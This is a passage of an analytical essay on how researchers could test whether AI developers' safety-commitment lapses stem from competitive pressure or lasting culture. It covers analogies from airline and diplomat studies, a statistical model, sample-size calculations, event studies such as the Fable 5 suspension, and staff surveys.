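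BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. This would make sense if airlines are most tempted to save money on safety when a profit target is just within reach. A researcher who assumed that the poorest company was always under the most pressure would miss this pattern.

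### Different actors under the same rules

Until 2002, the city could do little when United Nations officials in Manhattan ignored parking tickets, because they had diplomatic immunity. Officials from many countries parked in the same streets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used this situation to study how much people's behaviour depends on the norms they bring from home.

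The 2006 working paper *Cultures of Corruption* compared diplomats' unpaid parking violations with existing survey measures of corruption in their home countries. Diplomats from high-corruption countries had significantly more unpaid violations, and these differences persisted over time, as one would expect if they reflected a lasting disposition.

In 2002 the city gained the right to confiscate violators' diplomatic plates. Unpaid violations then dropped sharply, according to *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*. The diplomats still represented the same countries, so a sudden change in national norms probably doesn't explain the drop.

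Fisman and Miguel could therefore make both comparisons with the same data. The table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year (invented) | No enforcement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **High-corruption country** | 40 | 2 |
| **Low-corruption country** | 4 | 0.2 |

Within a column, both countries face the same situation, so the difference between them shows the effect of norms. The effect of enforcement is the difference between the two columns for the same country. In this example, diplomats from the high-corruption country commit ten times as many violations under both rules, but enforcement shrinks the gap from 36 tickets to fewer than two. Actors can therefore differ greatly in disposition even when the situation has a larger effect.

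The design needed three things that few settings offer together: many actors who faced the same rules, a change in those rules that the actors did not choose, and the same measure of behaviour before and after the change.

The study still could not show that corruption norms were the only difference between countries. Fisman and Miguel found more violations among diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably, so some may have ignored tickets out of resentment. Governments also choose their diplomats, who may not reflect the country's general culture. And because the new rule covered every country at once, there was no unaffected group to show whether something else had changed that year, although any other change would have had to be large to explain such a sharp drop.

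The study is also about enforcement rather than competition, since diplomats do not lose business to rivals who park illegally. It therefore shows only that norms and circumstances can both matter, and how to measure each.

Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research by two of them, Pierce and Snyder, which found that vehicle inspectors who change jobs adapt to the usual pass rate at their new station. This suggests that leniency depends mainly on the station rather than the inspector. The finding does not show whether inspectors adopt the station's culture, follow orders or respond to local competition.

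An experiment can try to isolate culture more directly. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether thinking about their work made about 200 bank employees less honest. They randomly assigned the employees to answer either questions that reminded them of their jobs or questions about unrelated matters. The employees then reported the results of coin tosses and could gain by claiming more wins than they had.

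Bownds (2014) writes in *Banking culture of dishonesty* that the group not reminded of banking reported wins in about 50% of tosses, the rate expected by chance, while the group thinking about banking reported wins in about 58%. If the coins were fair, the second group reported roughly one in six of its losing tosses as wins.

Cohn and colleagues randomly chose which employees thought about banking, so the employees' personalities are unlikely to explain the difference. Bank employees were not more dishonest than people in other industries, according to Newswise's *Banking Culture Favors Dishonest Behavior, Study Finds*. Similar reminders also did not make students or employees from other industries less honest. The researchers concluded that the business culture of banking weakens honesty.

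This conclusion assumes that the questions about work affected people only by bringing banking culture to mind. They might also have made people think about money, or about what the researchers expected of a banker. A reader's comment on Bownds's post cites Marek Vranka and Petr Houdek, who raised the possibility that the comparison group's questions made its members cheat less than usual.

In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that they had repeated the experiment with bankers in other countries and found that thinking about work did not significantly increase dishonesty. The original finding may have been a fluke, or it may hold for some banks but not others. Banks that agree to such a study may also be more honest than those that refuse. In any of these cases, one experiment in one setting is too little evidence to judge a whole industry's culture.

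### When competition discourages misconduct

Competition does not always make companies behave worse. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes a study in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that committed misconduct later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those that faced competition.

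New York's inspection stations most likely differed because drivers there wanted the misconduct, while other people breathed the polluted air. Customers who dislike a company's conduct can punish it by leaving, which is easier when it has rivals. When an AI developer shortens its safety tests, its customers are more like New York's drivers, because they get the model sooner and most of the danger falls on others.

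The number of competitors may matter less than how they compete. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small companies are not vulnerable to misconduct if the companies respond to new rivals by specializing in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

### What does not carry over to AI developers

These studies depended on conditions that the AI industry mostly lacks.

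| What made the studies possible | The position with AI developers |
|---|---|
| **Many actors or many years:** thousands of inspection stations, or 35 airlines over three decades | About a dozen companies with safety frameworks, most of them published since 2024 |
| **A standard outcome:** a passed test, an accident or an unpaid ticket | Late reports, skipped tests, rewritten promises and disputed exceptions |
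| **Rules written by someone else:** emissions limits and parking laws | Frameworks that each developer writes and can change |
| **Systematic records:** a result for every inspection, and accidents that are hard to hide | Lapses that a developer discloses or an outsider happens to discover |
| **A group under little pressure:** stations without outside customers, or scientists with little need to publish | Hardly any frontier developer without close rivals |

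The most basic problem is the small number of cases. Rose's data contained nearly 1,000 accidents, but her main estimate was still imprecise, and the results became inconclusive when she divided the data into shorter periods. If AI developers had an average of ten known lapses a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about three in either direction (√10 ≈ 3.2). An effect the size of Rose's, about 7%, would change the total by less than one.

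AI developers' lapses also differ so much that adding them up may not make sense. A failed emissions test means much the same at every station, and Hill and Stein could compare very different proteins because the archive scored them all the same way. Nobody has a similar score for weighing late safety reports against an abandoned promise to pause.

When companies write their own rules, competitive pressure can appear to have the opposite effect. An emissions inspection station that faces a new rival must either follow the state's standard or break it, because it can't lower the standard itself. An AI developer has the further option of rewriting its rule, so the number of breaches could fall under pressure even as safeguards got weaker.

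New York's records include honest tests as well as suspicious ones, so Bennett and colleagues could calculate the share of cars each station passed. Outsiders know about some of the promises AI developers have broken but seldom know how often developers have kept them, so they cannot calculate a lapse rate.

Rose's study also shows how misleading voluntary reports can be. Besides accidents, she examined lesser incidents, many of which the airlines reported themselves. International flights seemed to have only 1–5% as many of these incidents as comparable domestic flights, although her accident data suggested that international flights were more dangerous. She thinks missing reports are at least part of the reason. She also warns that careful airlines may report more of their incidents, and counts of AI developers' lapses have the same bias.

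The hardest gap to fill may be the lack of a comparison group that faces little competitive pressure. Stations that tested only their own vehicles did the same work as their neighbours without competing for customers. In AI, a university laboratory or a small company may face less pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not train comparable models or make comparable promises, so any difference in its behaviour could come from differences in the work rather than from weaker competition.

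## Research designs for AI developers

Every frontier developer faces competitive pressure, but how much varies over time, sometimes because of events outside the developer's control. With a full record of kept and broken commitments, researchers could use that variation to test whether pressure explains lapses. No published study appears to have combined such a record with a separate measure of pressure. Of the two that come closest, both from 2026, one tracks changes to developers' safety frameworks and the other puts volunteers in a simulated AI race.

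### A record of every commitment that fell due

The record needs a row for each time a commitment fell due, whether or not the developer kept it. If a company promises a safety report with every major model, each major release adds a row. A pause commitment falls due only when a model crosses a threshold, and the developer usually decides whether one has, so coders need to be able to mark a case as unclear. Fewer cases would be unclear if companies followed Wang and colleagues' advice to state in each commitment what evidence would show that they had met it.

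Coders also need the exact wording in force on the day of the lapse. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers and found nine cases where a developer had changed a document without giving it a new version number. Two of those changes were material.

Zhu then followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. This is the best existing data on weakened commitments, and it includes the commitments that stayed the same. It does not record whether developers kept their commitments or how much pressure they faced. A change in wording also may not match a change in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might improve its internal process while simplifying the public text.

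Counting changes also treats minor and major ones alike. Zhu counted 16 existing commitments that changed in Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, of which only 6 became weaker, compared with 17 of 24 in the previous revision. Yet the Future of Life Institute judged that the company had in effect voided its pause commitments by this version. Researchers could have experts rate each commitment's importance before anyone looks at what happened to it.

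The people who judge whether a developer's commitment lapsed should not know the competitive context. Someone who knows that a rival launched a better model the day before may be quicker to call an ambiguous delay a lapse. One team could collect the evidence and remove names, dates and mentions of rivals, and a second team could then judge it. Some members of the second team would still recognize the company, so the researchers could ask each member to guess it and check whether the results hold among those who guessed wrong.

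Zhu's checks were only partly blind. AI models did most of the coding, and fresh copies of them re-coded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes. They agreed on the direction of change, or that there was none, in 83% of rows. But they read the original documents, so they could presumably tell which developer's framework they were coding. No human coded the commitments independently of Zhu.

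Coding errors make a real effect look smaller. Suppose developers lapse on 10% of commitments under low pressure and 30% under high pressure. If coders miss a fifth of the lapses and wrongly count 5% of kept commitments as lapses, the measured rates are 12.5% and 27.5%, a difference of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

A separate team should measure competitive pressure, using definitions fixed before it sees any lapses. It could start with the calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which lists 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The calendar was compiled to study share prices, so whoever chose the dates had no reason to favour either explanation of safety lapses. It leaves out xAI, and the team would still need to measure how threatening each release was.

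Researchers could measure how long safety reviews take, as well as whether commitments lapse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. If developers published these figures, researchers could see pressure shorten a review, for example from 20 days to 14, even when no commitment lapsed. Better software can also shorten reviews, so a shorter time alone would not show that a review had become worse.

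### The statistical model

With such a record, researchers could estimate a simple model of the chance that a developer lapses on a commitment:

lapse probability = developer effect + response × pressure + period effect

- **The developer effect** is the part of a developer's lapse rate that stays the same whatever pressure it faces. Safety culture could contribute to it, but so could a powerful board or unusually ambitious promises.
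- **Pressure** is the developer's score on the separate measure, taken before it decided whether to keep the commitment. Otherwise the lapse could affect the score, since a company that cuts its tests may release sooner and catch up with its rivals.
- **The response** is how much the lapse probability rises with each unit of pressure. It can differ between developers.
- **The period effect** is whatever raises or lowers every developer's lapse rate in the same quarter. When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, for example, all large developers gained a reason to be careful.

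Suppose a developer has a developer effect of 10% and a response of 4 percentage points per unit of pressure, and faces 5 units in a quarter with a period effect of 3 points. Its lapse probability is 10 + 4 × 5 + 3 = 33%.

Without period effects, the model could attribute the effect of a new law to a change in competition. But period effects also remove the effect of any increase in pressure that is the same for every developer. Suppose developer A's pressure rises from 2 to 5 units between two quarters and B's rises from 4 to 7. If each unit raises the lapse rate by 4 points, competition raises both developers' rates by 12 points. The model assigns the whole rise to the period effect because it is the same for both developers.

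If the model includes period effects, a small estimated response would show only that differences in pressure between developers hardly matter. Rivalry between the United States and China could still be making every American developer less careful without affecting the estimate. Researchers can also run the model without period effects, but then the estimated response includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If the two estimates differ widely, researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the common trend comes from competition.

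If A and B respond differently to pressure, a rise in common pressure shows how much their responses differ, but not how large each one is. When pressure rises by 3 units for everyone and B's lapse rate rises by 12 points more than A's, B's response is larger by 4 points per unit. The model is still consistent with responses of 0 and 4 or of 6 and 10.

### Two invented results

In both examples below, each of two developers makes 20 releases under low pressure and 20 under high pressure. Each release carries one commitment, and all the releases fall in the same period.

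| First example | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 2 lapses in 20 (10%) | 6 lapses in 20 (30%) |
| **Developer B** | 8 lapses in 20 (40%) | 12 lapses in 20 (60%) |

High pressure raises the lapse rate by 20 percentage points for both developers, and B's rate is 30 points higher than A's at either level of pressure. Keeping pressure low throughout would have prevented 8 of the 28 lapses, and making B as reliable as A would have prevented 12. Doing both would have prevented 20, the sum of the two, so each explanation accounts for a separate part of the lapses in this example.

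| Second example | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 2 lapses in 20 (10%) | 2 lapses in 20 (10%) |
| **Developer B** | 2 lapses in 20 (10%) | 12 lapses in 20 (60%) |

Here the developer effects are equal, at 10%, but B has a response of 50 points and A has none. Low pressure throughout would have prevented 10 of the 18 lapses. Giving B the same response as A would have prevented the same 10, because each required both high pressure and B's response to it.

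A researcher who looked only at developer effects would conclude that the two companies had equally good cultures. That could be badly wrong, because a culture that works only when little is at stake is arguably a poor one. The average response to pressure would not reveal the problem either. It is 20 points in the first example and 25 in the second, although A is immune to pressure in only one of them. Researchers should therefore estimate each developer's response separately.

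Whether two responses count as equal also depends on the scale. In the first example, pressure adds 20 points to each rate, but this triples A's rate and raises B's by only half. On a proportional scale, A's response is larger. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

### How many releases a study would need

Twenty releases per group are too few to detect even a large effect reliably. Take developer A in the first example, whose lapse rate rises from 10% to 30%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

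√(0.1 × 0.9/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 0.12

The rise of 0.20 is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the true rates were 10% and 30%, a study of this size would detect the difference only about 37% of the time.

Researchers usually want a chance of at least 80%, which they call 80% power. The number of releases needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.2² ≈ 59

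That makes 118 releases for one developer. A company with six major releases a year would need almost 20 years to make them, and its leaders, rivals and products would change many times in that time.

Combining data from several developers makes an effect easier to detect if they respond to pressure alike. In the first example, the combined data for A and B show a rise of about 2.0 standard errors. But testing whether developers respond differently takes more data. If pressure raised B's lapse rate from 10% to 30% and left A's at 10%, a study would need about 95 releases in each of the four groups to detect the difference. A difference as large as the one in the second example would be detectable with 20 releases per group, at about 3.1 standard errors.

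Counting more commitments per release adds little information, because a rushed launch that causes a company to miss one commitment will probably cause it to miss others. If each release has ten commitments and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, the ten provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Measuring the length of safety reviews would help more. If reviews typically vary by 8 days and pressure shortens them by 6, about 28 releases per group would be enough to detect the difference.

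A permutation test avoids some of the formulas that become unreliable in small samples. To test developer A's rise from 2 lapses to 6, a researcher would shuffle the labels "low pressure" and "high pressure" among its 40 releases many times and count how often the gap is at least that large. About 24% of shuffles produce such a gap, so the result is weak evidence. The shuffling should keep neighbouring releases together, since pressure tends to last for months.

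A small sample limits what a permutation test can show. Zhu compared three revisions that developers explained in prose with five explained in itemized lists. There are 56 ways to assign those labels, and the observed gap in unannounced changes was not unusual among them (p = 0.13). If three of six developers depend on outside capital, there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from the six. Even if those three had the highest lapse rates, that result would occur by chance one time in 20.

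A developer with few releases can look very good or very bad by luck. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling each developer's estimate towards the industry average, more strongly when there is less data. Suppose the average lapse rate is 25% and the method gives that average the weight of 10 releases. If two developers both have a raw lapse rate of 60%, the one with 3 lapses in 5 releases gets an estimate of (3 + 2.5)/15 ≈ 37%, and the one with 30 lapses in 50 releases gets (30 + 2.5)/60 ≈ 54%.

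Researchers can use partial pooling to estimate each developer's response to pressure, combining the developer's own data with the average across developers. The right weight for that average depends on how much developers differ, but half a dozen companies provide little evidence about that. Partial pooling could also make an unusual company look ordinary. Reports should show the results with several weights.

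### Events that developers did not choose

An event study compares behaviour shortly before and after a dated event. It is most convincing if the developer neither caused the event nor saw it coming, which rules out most launches that companies time against one another. Suppose that after an event, the time safety teams get for their reviews rises from 10 to 14 days at the most exposed developers and from 12 to 13 days at less exposed ones. The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (13 − 12) = 3 days.

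Researchers should measure exposure to competition well before the event they are studying. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does this for independent researchers who look for security flaws in software. Some of them gained a new competitor when software companies received Anthropic's Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing and began finding flaws themselves. The study measures each researcher's exposure in 2024, a year before its main data begin. People chosen because they had just found many flaws in the affected software would probably find fewer afterwards even without the new competitor. A study of AI developers could similarly measure how much each company's customers overlapped with a rival's in the year before the event.

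DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 is one candidate event for studying the effects of competitive pressure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how the Chinese company released a capable reasoning model under a permissive licence, outside the control of any American developer. American developers did not choose the date, and the model threatened those that charged for similar abilities.

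But it is unclear when the pressure began. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the model's use had circulated, and notes that other important news came out at the same time. The Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks was three weeks away, so a simple comparison could not separate DeepSeek's effect from the deadline's.

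The launch of the Kimi K3 model by Moonshot, another Chinese company, is a possible second event. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) fell by 35.1%. But Z.ai, which investors thought was the most threatened company, has no published safety framework and so had no framework commitments to break. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the same month would complicate any comparison among American developers.

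A rival's announcement can also change more than competitive pressure. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer whose warning about a danger also reveals that it has built something capable enough to find the danger. The warning makes racing look riskier to a competitor, but the sign of progress makes catching up more valuable. If the two effects cancel out, an event study could find no change even though competition mattered.

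### The suspension of Fable 5

A US government ban briefly took a rival model off the market in June 2026, which is rarer than the arrival of a new one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of partners. Three days later the government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

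For about 19 days, Anthropic's competitors did not have to compete with its best public model. If competitive pressure causes safety lapses, these companies should have spent more time on safety during that period, and the ones that share the most customers with Anthropic should have changed the most. If a company's lapses come from a lasting disposition, it should have behaved much as before.

But the order also gave other developers a reason to fear the government. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and any company might have worried that its own model would be next. The table shows how the events of those weeks probably affected other developers.

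| Date in 2026 | Event | Competition from the affected model | Fear of government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 June** | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI. | No change | Higher |
| **9 June** | Anthropic releases Fable 5. | Higher | No clear change |
| **12 June** | The government orders the restrictions, and Anthropic suspends the model. | Lower | Higher |
| **26 June** | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request. | Lower than after a full release | Higher |
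| **1 July** | Fable 5 returns. | Higher | Probably somewhat lower |

OpenAI's limited release is the largest complication. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only about 20 partners received the model at first. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) confirms that the administration had asked for the restriction, so OpenAI's caution that week is not evidence that losing a rival had given it more time. OpenAI released the model more widely after further talks with the government, which Sam Altman said had led to "many" changes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026).

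Researchers could partly separate the effect of fear of the government from that of weaker competition by comparing different kinds of commitment. The government was worried about cyberattacks, so fear of it should have improved cyber safeguards most. Weaker competition should have left more time for all safety work, including biological tests and safety reports. Researchers could also study the period after 1 July, when competition returned in full but some of the fear probably remained. If reviews became shorter again immediately, competition would be the more likely cause.

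The suspension has other limits as an experiment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that its other models remained available, so Anthropic was still competing with other developers. Nobody knew how long the order would last, and a company would be unlikely to change a six-month plan for what might be a few days of reduced competition. The comparison should exclude Amazon, because a report by its researchers led to the order.

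The sample would also be very small. If four competitors each had five commitments falling due per month, about 13 would fall within the 19 days. If 20% of commitments normally lapse, there would be about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of seeing no lapses even if the suspension had no effect. A perfect record during the suspension would therefore be only moderate evidence of an effect. Review times or internal schedules would be more informative than lapses.

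Any conclusion from these events rests on four assumptions:

- The developers under study did not cause the event or adjust to it in advance.
- Without the event, more and less exposed developers would have changed by the same amount.
- The event affected safety work only through competitive pressure.
- The less exposed developers were largely unaffected, and so provide a fair comparison.

The third assumption is clearly doubtful for Fable 5. Researchers can help check the second with a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for dates on which nothing relevant happened and should usually find no effect. If the calculation shows a rise in review time of at least three days for 30 of 200 such dates, a three-day rise during the suspension is unremarkable. Researchers can also test an outcome that competition should not affect, such as the punctuality of routine tax filings. An apparent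 effect there would suggest that something else had changed.

### Internal documents and court records

Process tracing follows one decision step by step and checks whether the evidence fits each link in a proposed chain of causes. It can therefore say something about a single lapse, which the statistical model cannot. Suppose a company publishes a safety report three weeks late after a rival's launch. If the launch caused the delay, the records should show that:

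1. the original schedule left enough time to finish the report
2. the people in charge learned of the rival's launch before they changed the schedule
3. they then moved the release forward or gave the report's writers other work
4. the writers missed the deadline for that reason

If the schedule was already too short a month before the rival's launch, the launch was not the main cause. Culture would be a better explanation if the writers had also asked for more time in months without a rival's launch and managers had routinely refused. The records might also show that both contributed, for example if the launch made the schedule tight and a manager then ignored a tester's warning.

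The best sources on whether competitive pressure led to a lapse are calendars, drafts and messages from before the decision. Courts and regulators can force companies to hand over such material, but court records are a biased sample. Each side presents the documents that help its case, lawyers keep some communications confidential, and staff who expect a lawsuit write more carefully. Researchers should therefore seek complete series, such as the minutes of every release meeting over two years.

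Researchers should also study launches without a known lapse, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 after its "code red". If managers overruled OpenAI's testers before that release just as they did before a launch with a known lapse, overruling testers is not enough to explain why only one of the launches led to a lapse.

A search for messages in which someone knowingly trades safety for speed would miss some causes of safety commitment lapses. Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who explained NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger through "structural secrecy", in which specialized teams each saw their own part of the work and nobody could see how the small deviations added up.

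Zhu also shows how researchers can test two mechanisms against each other. Structural secrecy predicts that developers will fail to announce some changes to their frameworks, but not that they will hide weakenings in particular. If organizations display good rules to outsiders while acting differently, weakenings should be harder to spot than strengthenings. Developers' published accounts of their changes did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This fits the second mechanism better, though Zhu does not infer intent to deceive.

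Process tracing cannot show how common a cause is. Ten well-documented lapses caused by rivals' launches would not reveal how often launches had no such effect, and companies that open their archives may differ from those that refuse.

### Asking staff about the same decision

A scenario survey can vary the competition while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could ask staff at several developers to imagine that a model is due for release in two weeks and that a promised biological test will take four weeks. Half the staff, chosen at random, would read that a rival had released a better model the day before. The others would read that the rival had postponed its model by three months. Everyone would then estimate the chance that their company would finish the test before releasing the model.

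Because the researchers assign the versions at random, a difference between the two groups' answers must come from the rival's behaviour or from chance. The answers would fill in a table like the invented ones above, with a row for each company and a column for each version. By the same sample-size calculation, 59 people per group would be enough if 10% of staff in one group and 30% in the other expected their company to skip the test. Researchers could find those 118 employees much more easily than 118 releases.

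However, the survey measures what staff expect, not what leaders do. Most engineers have never made a release decision, and pessimistic employees may misjudge their chief executive. It would help to ask respondents separately what they themselves would recommend. If most would finish the test but expect their leaders to skip it, the attitude of ordinary staff is unlikely to be the cause.

Staff may also fear for their jobs or guess the purpose of the study. An outside organization should run it, keep the answers anonymous, and vary other details, such as the size of the model or the season, so that the rival does not stand out. Staff who take part may be more critical than their colleagues. That would distort comparisons between companies more than comparisons between versions, because the critics would be spread evenly across both versions.

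No survey of this kind among developers' staff seems to exist. The closest experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited 338 people online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

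Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later, exploratory analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. Players who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

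These results look like a response to pressure. But players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, which looks more like a disposition. The experiment cannot show how much competition matters overall, because every player had a rival. The participants were not AI developers, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm the public.

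Language models playing the part of staff would be a poor substitute for real employees, though a cheaper one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in similar race games and found that they could play the same game differently when it was presented in an equivalent way. A difference in their responses to two versions of a scenario might therefore come from the wording and be no guide to how real employees would respond.

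### Predictions to register in advance

Both explanations are flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. Researchers can prevent this by pre-registering their predictions, which means publishing them before seeing the data. They can do this even for past events, such as the Fable 5 suspension, if nobody has yet collected the relevant records.

The predictions must distinguish evidence that pressure has little effect from having too little data to tell. Suppose the lapse rate is 20% under both low and high pressure. Even if a study observed no difference, it would need about 123 releases in each group for its 95% confidence interval to exclude a rise of more than 10 percentage points. Ruling out a moderate effect therefore takes more data than detecting a large one.

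The thresholds in the table are suggestions. A result like the first invented example would count against neither explanation, because pressure and lasting differences would both have a clear effect.

| Design | What would count against competitive pressure | What would count against lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| **Record of commitments** | The data rule out a rise of more than 10 points from low to high pressure, with and without period effects. | The data rule out gaps of more than 10 points between developers at any given level of pressure. |
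| **Fable 5 suspension** | The most exposed developers' review times change no more than on placebo dates, and the data are precise enough to rule out a change of three days. | Developers with good and bad records lengthen their reviews by similar amounts, then shorten them again after 1 July. |
| **Internal documents** | In at least eight of ten lapses that followed a rival's launch, the plan already left too little time before the launch. | In at least eight of ten such lapses, the plan left enough time until the launch, and the developer kept similar commitments in quiet periods. |
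| **Staff survey** | The data rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the rival's launch and its delay. | Staff at different companies give nearly the same answers to each version. |
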